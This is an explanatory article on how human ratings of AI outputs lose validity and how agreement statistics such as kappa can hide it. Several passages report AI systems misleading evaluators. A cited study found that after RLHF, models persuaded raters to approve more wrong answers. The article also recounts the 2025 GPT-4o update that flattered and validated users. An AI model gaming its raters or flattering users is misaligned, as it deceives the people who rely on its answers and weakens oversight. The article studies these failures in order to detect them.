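# Empirical indicators that human evaluation of AI outputs has stopped being reliable

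## What a reliable evaluation is and how it can fail

Human evaluation of AI means having people judge an AI system's outputs, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two summaries is better, or whether a program does what its user asked for. Developers use these judgments to train their systems, compare them and decide whether to release them. Anyone who acts on a chatbot's answer has also judged it. An evaluator, or rater, is anyone who makes such judgments, whether a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user.

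Human evaluation of AI outputs assumes that evaluators can tell good work from bad. When they lack the knowledge, time or attention to do this, their ratings may look as orderly as before but no longer reflect quality. This can become more likely as models improve, because the errors that remain are often the ones people find hard to see.

### Where human judgments enter

Evaluators' mistakes spread furthest when their judgments are used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict text and adjust it toward answers people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps. Annotators rank alternative outputs. The developer then combines the rankings, uses them to train a reward model that can score any output, and fine-tunes the language model to produce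 outputs that score well. Mistakes in the rankings therefore become part of the training target. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model gives confident wrong answers high scores, and the language model learns to write them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating preference data and reward models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how some of the work of human raters has shifted to AI-generated feedback and to rewards that a program can verify, as in mathematics and code. Most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF, though, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). Developers can also reuse old judgments without collecting new ones. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model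 and no new human labels, so it inherited any errors in that reward model.

People also compare finished models. On Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, a user asks a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes, which produce a ranking of more than a hundred models. Developers also run their own checks before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists hands-on sessions by internal experts and trials with a small number of users, in which the company counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Lastly, users judge an answer when they read it, believe it and move on, which mostly leaves no record.

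### Consistency and validity

In everyday speech, a reliable evaluation is one that people can safely act on. In measurement science, reliability means only consistency, or getting the same verdict on repetition, while validity means that the verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. An evaluation can be consistent without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Validity does require consistency, because an instrument that gives a different reading every time measures nothing.

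A little algebra shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose rater $j$ gives output $i$ the score

$$x_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij},$$

where $q_i$ is the output's true quality, $b_i$ is a bias that all raters share (extra credit for length, say) and $e_{ij}$ is the rater's individual error. If the three are uncorrelated, the consistency between raters is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

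The shared bias $b$ is in the numerator of the consistency ratio, so it counts as signal. With $\mathrm{Var}(q)=\mathrm{Var}(e)=1$ and no shared bias, consistency is 0.5. Adding a shared bias with variance 2 raises consistency to 0.75 but lowers the share of variance that reflects quality from a half to a quarter. Hiring more raters averages out the error $e$ but does not reduce $b$.

Validity also depends on which claim the ratings are used to support. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that user satisfaction may be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness but not of factual accuracy.

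### Three rates

To score an evaluator, someone has to supply a gold label for each output, meaning the verdict treated as correct. (Gold labels can themselves be wrong, a problem that returns below.) Take 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty according to the gold labels:

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator marks as faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
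| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator marks as faulty, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The false approval rate is the share of faulty outputs that the evaluator approves, 8 of 20, or 40 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator marks as faulty, 4 of 80, or 5 percent. The detection and false alarm rates should be read together, because an evaluator who marks every output as faulty detects every fault.

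This evaluator is right 88 times in 100, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 80 times. If the model improved until only 4 outputs in 100 were faulty, that person would be right 96 times and still detect none of the faults. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against using raw percent agreement as the test a grader must pass, and recommends separate rates for good and bad cases, along with the proportion of each. That advice concerns AI graders, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

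Papers differ in how they name and calculate the false approval rate. Some call it the false positive rate, but that term means the false alarm rate in a study that counts a found fault as the "positive". Others divide the number of wrong approvals by the number of approved outputs. In the table, 8 of 84 approvals are wrong, just under 10 percent. This percentage falls when the model improves, even if the evaluator is no better at finding faults.

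### Four ways to miss a fault

An evaluation can fail because the evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. Most people can see that a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can spot an error in doctoral mathematics, as Huyen observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high school graduates judged AI answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Those who saw only the answer judged correctly 80 percent of the time on problems they said they knew, but 46.7 percent of the time on problems they said they could not solve, where guessing would average 50 percent. The groups are small, but the gap between them is large.

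Evaluation can fail because raters lack time. Huyen gives the example of a book summary. A rater can reject gibberish at a glance, but a coherent summary may still misreport the book. Checking it means reading the book, which takes hours, so a rater with a quota will judge the prose instead.

Evaluations can fail when raters don't pay attention. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, acknowledges that some voters may not read both answers carefully. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as a tractable problem. A standard remedy is the attention check, an item that any rater who is paying attention should get right, but passing one shows little more than basic attention. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo inserted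 responses written for a different prompt, and raters scored these lower than the proper response over 97 percent of the time. Crowd raters in the same project still missed factual errors.

*Persuasion.* Hosking and colleagues also gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, then compared the crd raters' error counts with their own careful labels on a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd undercounted factual errors overall, more so when the text was assertive and less so when it was cautious. The researchers concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the gap changed with tone.

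Formatting may have a similar effect, but the evidence is more ambiguous. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, vocabulary and model identity. Bold text might sway hurried readers, or it might be more common in answers that are better organized. The adjusted ranking was not demonstrably better than the raw one as a guide to capability.

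In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who could not check an answer accepted more than half of the wrong ones, even with money at stake. The researchers also conclude that reasoning traces (the model's working, shown to the user) and one-sided explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, but their figures show a weaker effect. With a reasoning trace, participants accepted 75.0 percent of correct answers, up from 60.4 percent with no explanation, while acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, at 54.0 percent with a trace and 54.2 percent without. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0 percent, but each condition had 25 participants who saw four wrong answers each, so a difference of four points is well within chance.

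Training changes a model's outputs and can make them more persuasive, but it does not reduce the evaluator's knowledge, time or attention. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after RLHF with a task-specific reward, evaluators' false approval rate rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on question answering and from 29.6 to 47.9 percent on programming.

### Why ratings cannot certify themselves

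Suppose ten raters check reports for accuracy, and all judge by whether the references look properly formed. They will agree on nearly everything, even if the model invented every reference and their verdicts are all wrong. They would give the same verdicts if the well-formed references were all genuine and the verdicts were right.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove the general version. Let $z$ stand for whatever the judges can see. Let $g(z)$ be the probability that the panel approves an output that looks like $z$, and $\eta(z)$ the probability that such an output is in fact sound. If the verdict depends on the truth only through $z$, the panel is right with probability

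$$g\eta + (1-g)(1-\eta).$$

When the panel always approves, $g=1$ and its accuracy is $\eta$. But the verdicts have the same distribution whatever $\eta$ is, so no statistic computed from the verdicts can reveal the panel's accuracy, however many judges join. Chang and Zhang wrote about AI agents, but the proof requires only that the judges see the truth through the same clues, as many human panels do.

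Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, which is clear even without a gold label. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic and states that it does not go off when every judge makes the same mistake. Statistical corrections have a similar limitation. Dawid and Skene's classic method estimates each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreements alone, assuming that judges err independently given the true answer. When their errors are correlated, the method can count agreement on a wrong answer as evidence for it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) concludes that such estimates do not replace labels.

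So every test of an evaluator needs a check from outside the evaluator, and that check has to cover the outputs where the errors are. Re-checking the 16 outputs marked as faulty in the table above would expose the 4 false alarms but none of the 8 false approvals, which are among the 84 outputs not re-checked. Chang and Zhang give a similar example in which human experts check AI reviewers. Three AI reviewers send 200 of 1,000 papers to the experts, who accept 120. On that evidence alone, the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13 to 100 percent of the acceptable papers. If the experts also checked a random sample of 192 of the 800 papers the reviewers did not send, they could estimate what share of the whole collection was acceptable but missed, to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

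Gold labels are outside evidence only to the extent that the people who wrote them could see what the rater could not. Coyne notes that developers commonly validate annotators against labels the designers wrote, or against one another. Neither check helps if the task is beyond what the designers can evaluate too. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating the answer key as another test taker, which may be the one with the wrong answer.

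The indicators differ mainly in what outside information they add to the original evaluation. A second rater is the cheapest addition but the least independent, and yields a rate of agreement. Adjudication, the re-examination of a disputed verdict with more time or evidence, can separate a rater's error from a question that has more than one defensible answer. Sometimes it finds that the model was right and the gold label needs correcting. An expert's verdict shows what a crowd rater missed, and professional human work, as in translation, provides a standard for testing claims that a machine has matched it. Planting faults at known places measures the detection rate directly. Review time can show that a review was too short to have found much, but not that a long one succeeded. Measured outcomes test whether users who felt helped actually were. Later events, such as a failure in use, reveal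 errors that every earlier check missed.

An indicator is leading if it moves before unreliable evaluation does harm and lagging if it moves afterwards. OpenAI saw both in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update looked good in automated evaluations and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, found the model flattering users and validating their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing the update within days. The testers' unease was the leading indicator, and the behaviour OpenAI saw after launch was the lagging one. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because the update's training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, so the trial measured much the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

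## Agreement between raters

The easiest check on a rater is to give the same outputs to a second rater and count how often the two reach the same verdict. This requires no gold label, so developers can do it even for outputs they could not grade themselves. Researchers have long treated high inter-rater agreement as the mark of good labels, though many never compute it. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a survey by Celikyilmaz and colleagues that found an agreement analysis in only 18 percent of 135 papers.

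### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier imagine two raters who each give the same label to 95 percent of items and a second label to the other 5 percent. If both assign labels at random in those proportions, they will both choose the common label on 90.25 percent of items (0.95 × 0.95) and the rare one on 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05). They will agree 90.5 percent of the time without looking at the outputs, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly worse than chance.

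Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa is the raters' agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

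*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0s and 1s. Meg uses 1 twice, Owen uses it four times, and they match on six items. Their observed agreement of 0.6 is only slightly above the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.04/0.44, or 0.09.

Krippendorff's own coefficient, alpha, starts from disagreement:

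$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Meg and Owen's observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.4. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn from the pool of all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) differ, which is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 0.095. For two raters with no missing data, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because kappa uses each rater's own mix of verdicts and alpha pools them. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats them as equivalent in this case.

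Alpha's advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. The analyst has to decide how much less, and the choice changes the result. For one set of ratings from 1 to 5 by four observers, Krippendorff obtains 0.74 when all disagreements count equally, 0.82 when the numbers are treated as ranks, and 0.85 when they are treated as evenly spaced points.

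### Conventional thresholds

Most of the verbal labels that researchers attach to kappa come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch needed the labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. They called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but in the same passage they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

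A kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale but "poor" on a later one by Altman. Haldar and Hockenmaier take 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement, which would rule out nearly everything that Landis and Koch call "substantial". None of these cut-offs is based on how much harm a given level of disagreement does. According to *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

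A more important problem with a fixed threshold here is that kappa depends on the outputs as well as the raters, so the same people can meet the threshold when rating one model's outputs and miss it when rating the next model's.

### The same raters on a better model

Suppose two raters each catch 80 percent of faulty outputs and wrongly flag 10 percent of sound ones, and they err independently. They first rate a batch from an old model, in which 40 percent of the outputs are faulty, and then a batch from a new model, in which 5 percent are faulty.

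On a faulty output the two agree if both catch the fault or both miss it, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On a sound output they agree with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Raw agreement is therefore

$$0.4 \times 0.68 + 0.6 \times 0.82 = 0.764$$

for the old model and

$$0.05 \times 0.68 + 0.95 \times 0.82 = 0.813$$

for the new one.

Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that each rater marks as faulty. For the old model, this share is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, so chance agreement is 0.38² + 0.62² = 0.529 and kappa is 0.50. For the new model, each rater marks 13.5 percent as faulty, so chance agreement is 0.766 and kappa is 0.20.

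The raters are exactly as skilled as before, but raw agreement rose from 76 to 81 percent and kappa fell from "moderate" to "slight". A manager who watched only one of these measures would wrongly conclude that the raters had improved or got worse.

The drop in kappa comes from the changing make-up of the marks. In 2,000 outputs from the old model, a rater marks about 760 as faulty, and 640 of those really are. In 2,000 from the new model, the rater marks 270, of which 190 are false alarms, and two independent raters seldom raise a false alarm on the same output. For two raters with the same detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

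$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(d-f)^2}{m(1-m)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of faulty outputs and $m = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$ is the share that each rater marks. Skill enters the numerator as $(d-f)^2$, which stays at 0.49 throughout. Everything else in the formula moves with the fault rate.

Real data show the same sensitivity. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two specialists who examined dogs' eyes before breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88 percent), but 52 of those agreements were that the dog could breed, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but split the agreements 27 to 26 between the two verdicts, kappa rose to 0.77.

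Some statisticians see kappa's low values at high raw agreement as a defect and recommend a replacement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, favour AC1, which keeps the form of kappa but calculates chance agreement differently (for two verdicts, as $2m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average share of items that raters give one of the verdicts). In their own data, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Raw agreement was 84 percent, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But the evaluators disagreed about the rare category: one found four community trials, another found six and the third found none. If the rare category is the one that matters, as it is when looking for faults in a good model, the AC1 of 0.88 is more misleading than the kappa of 0.04.

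AC1 doesn't measure rater skill either. In the two-model example, it rises from 0.55 to 0.76, again with no change in the raters.

Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is more useful, as Kowalska and colleagues suggest. Their two specialists scored 94 percent on "can breed" and 22 percent on "cannot". The measure for "faulty" is twice the number of outputs that both raters mark, divided by the total number of marks they make. In the example, agreement on "faulty" falls from 69 to 31 percent. That fall is real and matters to anyone who acts on a single mark, since most marks on the new model are now false alarms, but it does not mean that the raters have become worse at their job.

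### Two models with identical ratings

Now suppose the new model has not improved. It is still wrong 40 percent of the time, but 87.5 percent of its faulty outputs look sound to every rater. Perhaps the references it invents are now plausible.

Of 2,000 outputs, 800 are faulty, but 700 of those look sound. The raters treat these 700 like any other sound-looking output and mark 10 percent of them as faulty, for reasons unrelated to the actual fault. To the raters, 100 outputs look faulty and 1,900 look sound, the same split as with the improved model. The table shows the expected counts.

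| | Old model | Improved model | Model with hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 800 | 100 | 800 |
| Faulty outputs that look faulty | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Both raters mark as faulty | 524 | 83 | 83 |
| One rater marks as faulty | 472 | 374 | 374 |
| Both raters approve | 1,004 | 1,543 | 1,543 |
| Raw agreement | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Faulty outputs that both approve | 32 | 4 | 571 |
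| Each rater's true detection rate | 80% | 80% | 19% |

The detection rate in the last column is (100 × 0.8 + 700 × 0.1)/800, or 18.75 percent. This overstates how well raters detect faults, because in 70 of the 150 catches the rater objects to a faulty output without having seen what is wrong with it.

Every statistic that a developer could compute from the verdicts is the same for the improved model and the one with hidden faults, so the developer cannot use agreement alone to tell improvement from hidden error. Tracking these statistics over time would not help either, because agreement rises and kappa falls by the same amounts in both cases.

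The example is extreme because it assumes that no rater can see the hidden faults. In practice some raters will notice some of them, and their objections will show up as disagreement. But the direction of change is realistic, as the rise in false approvals after RLHF showed. Working conditions can have the same effect. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may inflate agreement.

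### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

Dawid and Skene's (1979) method seems to avoid this problem. It uses the verdicts alone to estimate the raters' error rates and the probability that each output is faulty. Plank (2022) still lists it among the ways to combine conflicting labels.

With two possible verdicts, the method needs at least three raters. Two raters produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of faulty outputs, plus a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each rater. With three raters, the data provide seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns.

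Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if rater $j$ marks output $i$ as faulty and 0 otherwise, and let $T_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that output $i$ is faulty.

1. Set each $T_i$ to the share of raters who marked output $i$.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Estimate the share of faulty outputs $\pi$ as the average of the $T_i$, and each rater's rates as
$$d_j = \frac{\sum_i T_i x_{ij}}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-T_i) x_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-T_i)}.$$
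3. Use these rates to recompute each $T_i$ by Bayes' rule:
$$T_i = \frac{\pi A_i}{\pi A_i + (1-\pi) B_i}.$$
Here $A_i$ is the probability of the verdicts on output $i$ if it is faulty. It is a product with one factor per rater, $d_j$ for a rater who marked the output and $1-d_j$ for one who did not. $B_i$ is the same product with $f_j$ in place of $d_j$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

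If three raters with the same skills as before judge outputs from the improved model in the table, and their verdicts occur in the expected proportions, the first pass gives estimates of 13.5 percent for the share of faulty outputs, 54 percent for the detection rate and 7 percent for the false alarm rate. Further passes gradually bring these estimates to the true values of 5, 80 and 10 percent, without any gold labels.

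The estimates also improve on a simple vote. An output that all three raters mark as faulty has a 96 percent probability of being faulty. The probability falls to 43 percent when only two raters mark it, so the method classifies the output as correct despite the majority vote. Faulty outputs are so rare that two false alarms and one correct approval are more likely than two correct detections and one miss.

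This method assumes that raters err independently. If they do, their verdicts correlate across outputs only because some outputs are faulty and others aren't. The method uses the correlation to infer the split between faulty and sound outputs that would explain it.

When raters share the same mistakes, another split also explains the correlation. The model with hidden faults produces the same verdicts, so the procedure again estimates that 5 percent of outputs are faulty and that raters flag 80 percent of faulty outputs and 10 percent of sound ones. The true figures are 40, 19 and 10 percent. When all three raters approve an output, the procedure puts the probability of a fault below 0.1 percent, but the true probability is 37 percent.

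The method has separated outputs that look faulty from outputs that look sound. Raters err independently within each group, so the model fits the data perfectly and a statistical test of the fit would not reject it. Adding more raters of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

The result is worse if someone on the panel can see the hidden faults. If an expert joins and marks exactly the 800 faulty outputs, the method will count 100 of those marks as correct, because those faults are visible, and the other 700 as false alarms among the 1,900 outputs it classifies as sound. The only fully accurate rater will then have an estimated false alarm rate of 37 percent, the worst on the panel. A developer who used these estimates to decide whose contract to renew would drop the expert.

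A thorough independent check of 100 randomly chosen outputs that all three raters had approved would show whether the model had really improved. It would find about 37 faulty outputs if the model had hidden faults, and probably none if it had improved.

### One rater on two occasions

A developer can measure agreement without hiring another rater by showing the same rater an output again after a delay. Self-agreement, also called intra-rater agreement, is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The developer can also calculate it as kappa or alpha by treating the two occasions as two raters.

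AI researchers seldom measure how consistently a rater judges the same item twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported this consistency, over half of them on machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to work out the time between the two judgments. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that the human ratings in existing benchmarks include no repeat judgments by the same rater.

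Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd raters label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and label them again two weeks later. Raters repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time. Two different raters matched 66.7 percent of the time, so much of the apparent disagreement between people also occurs within one person. The researchers chose these texts because earlier raters had disagreed on them, and labels on ordinary texts would probably be more consistent.

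When a question has only one defensible answer, two contradictory verdicts from one rater or two cannot both be right, so self-agreement limits how accurate a rater can be. On such questions, a rater who changes 25.8 percent of verdicts, as these did on average, must be wrong in at least 12.9 percent of all the verdicts given. High self-agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a rater who is wrong in the same way every time has perfect self-agreement.

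Other measurements vary widely with the task and the delay:

- *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, slipped 80 hidden repeats into its labelling work. One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels and the other kept 67.
- *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) had graders score the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's self-agreement was 0.82 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. For the least consistent student grader, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.68.
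- Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, even though this reader had designed the labelling scheme. These labels have no right answer, so the figures measure a shifting interpretation more than error.

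Two studies in Abercrombie and colleagues' review tested several intervals between a rater's first and repeat ratings, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. A repeat after ten minutes may mostly test whether the rater remembers the earlier answer.

Self-agreement is best at detecting guesswork. A rater who can no longer judge the outputs and guesses at random will contradict about half of their own yes-or-no verdicts, so a fall in self-agreement on hidden repeats is an easy-to-collect early signal that the task has moved past the evaluator limit. A rater who relies on a surface cue instead shows no such fall, because the cue is still there the second time. In the example of the two models, self-agreement would be the same for both.

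Developers can make AI judges perfectly consistent, which lets them test whether consistency alone improves agreement with human labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier switched off random sampling in three AI judges, so that each always gave the same verdict on the same summary. Averaged over faulty and sound summaries, the best judge matched the human labels 79.2 percent of the time with sampling off and 79.4 percent in a single run with sampling on. The other two also did slightly worse with sampling off. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), another study of AI judges, recommends checking both consistency and agreement with independent human ratings.

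Repeating a comparison is more informative if the repeat changes something that shouldn't affect the judgment. For AI judges that compare two answers, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests swapping the order of the answers. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will be consistent on exact repeats but will contradict itself when the order is swapped, more often the stronger its bias. This test also works with people and needs no gold label, but it can only reveal biases that someone has thought to test for.

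## Separating evaluator error from ambiguous tasks

When two raters disagree about an output, one of them may have made a mistake, or the question may have more than one defensible answer. Falling agreement is a sign of unreliable evaluators only in the first case. If the task is too hard for the raters, the developer needs to give them more time or find more knowledgeable ones. If the task is ambiguous, new raters will disagree just as often, and pressing them to agree will hide a legitimate disagreement by forcing an arbitrary choice.

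### Disagreement without error

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk, and a more careful reading will not settle it.

Developers usually treat such splits as noise and remove them by majority vote. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie* criticized this practice and set out seven "myths" of annotation. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the article argues that raters disagree because the content is ambiguous, because the guidelines leave something out, or because the raters themselves differ. A split therefore gives information about the item and the instructions as well as the raters. Plank (2022) gave the name "human label variation" to cases where raters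 choose different labels for valid reasons.

Large panels of raters provide some of the evidence. In natural language inference, a rater reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes ChaosNLI, which collected 100 verdicts on each of about 3,000 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. The verdicts still varied on most items. If the earlier disagreement had come from occasional slips, nearly all of the 100 verdicts on each item should have matched.

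A single rater can also find several verdicts reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and trace it to missing context or loosely defined terms such as "toxic". Most rating forms make the rater pick one answer, which hides the indeterminacy. Suppose 100 raters split evenly on whether a comment is toxic. Fifty may be sure it is and fifty sure it isn't, or all 100 may think both answers reasonable and have picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the raters' views from forced choices unless raters have a rule for choosing when more than one answer seems right. For a yes-or-no question, a "Maybe" option with a clear rule for using it is enough. Otherwise, raters can tick every answer they find reasonable.

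Expertise doesn't always remove the variation. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They argue that disagreement between experts can reflect real differences in professional judgment. They trained a small language model to imitate each expert, and it matched 46 percent of one expert's scores not used in training but only 22 percent of another's. This evidence is indirect, since an expert may be hard to imitate because their standards are unusual or because their scoring is erratic.

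### Tests that separate the two

A team can change the conditions under which raters work and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

| Change | If raters were making errors | If several verdicts are defensible |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Verdicts converge as raters find what they missed | The split remains |
| More expertise | Experts agree with one another | Experts split too |
| Access to sources | Raters who check the facts reach the same verdict | Raters agree on the facts but still differ on the verdict |
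| Clearer instructions | Misreadings of the task disappear | The split shrinks only if the instructions choose one of the verdicts |
| Written reasons | Some reasons contain a mistake that others can point out | Opposing reasons both hold up |
| A second look | Raters withdraw some of their own verdicts | Raters stand by their verdicts |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A new rule that sarcasm counts as offensive will make raters agree more, but it doesn't show that those who had judged otherwise were wrong. Disagreement that persists after raters get more time doesn't prove that the task is ambiguous either, because extra time won't help a rater who lacks the necessary knowledge.

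Missing context complicates the choice between evaluator error and ambiguity, because it is a fault in the task that the designer can fix. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians judged whether a chatbot's answer met a stated criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases. Other physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that raters disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the question lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2 percent where it contained no uncertainty. They disagreed in only 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine itself was the sole source of uncertainty, perhaps because physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a good answer should mention both.

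This comparison is between different questions, though; nobody supplied the missing context and asked the same physicians again. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, and carelessness could account for much of the rest, since no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of one borderline condition only 53 percent of the time.

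*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured ambiguity separately from disagreement as people rated the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of comments. It then added context or had the raters deliberate, depending on whether an item's problem was ambiguity or disagreement. Among the most uncertain tenth of items, ambiguity fell by 21.4 percent for word pairs and 25.7 percent for comments, and disagreement fell by 22.2 and 11.2 percent.

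Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items from ChaosNLI and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator read all the reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason.

One passage said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the annotators had to decide whether inserts could cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the passage contradicted this, but withdrew that answer on the second look. Two others answered that the passage leaves the question open because it gives only the lowest price, and they kept their answer.

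The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and they completely withdrew 129 of them. Without the withdrawn labels, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers kept a label only if at least two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted the reason given for it, but part of that increase is automatic because this step discards minority views. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 and then to 1.28. It would have fallen to 1 if every item had one right answer and the review had caught every mistake. The disagreement in this dataset therefore came partly from evaluator error and partly from ambiguous tasks, which is probably the usual situation.

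Chew and colleagues reanalysed these second-round judgments to find the source of the disagreement. If it came mainly from hard items, whether a rater accepted another's reason should depend mostly on the item. If raters held different but coherent views, acceptance should depend more on who was judging whom. They found that both the item and the pair of raters had substantial effects, and concluded that the task had no single shared truth. The estimate is fragile because there were only four annotators. They also concede that two people may accept each other's reasons because they share a shortcut, or because both are experts and the others are novices.

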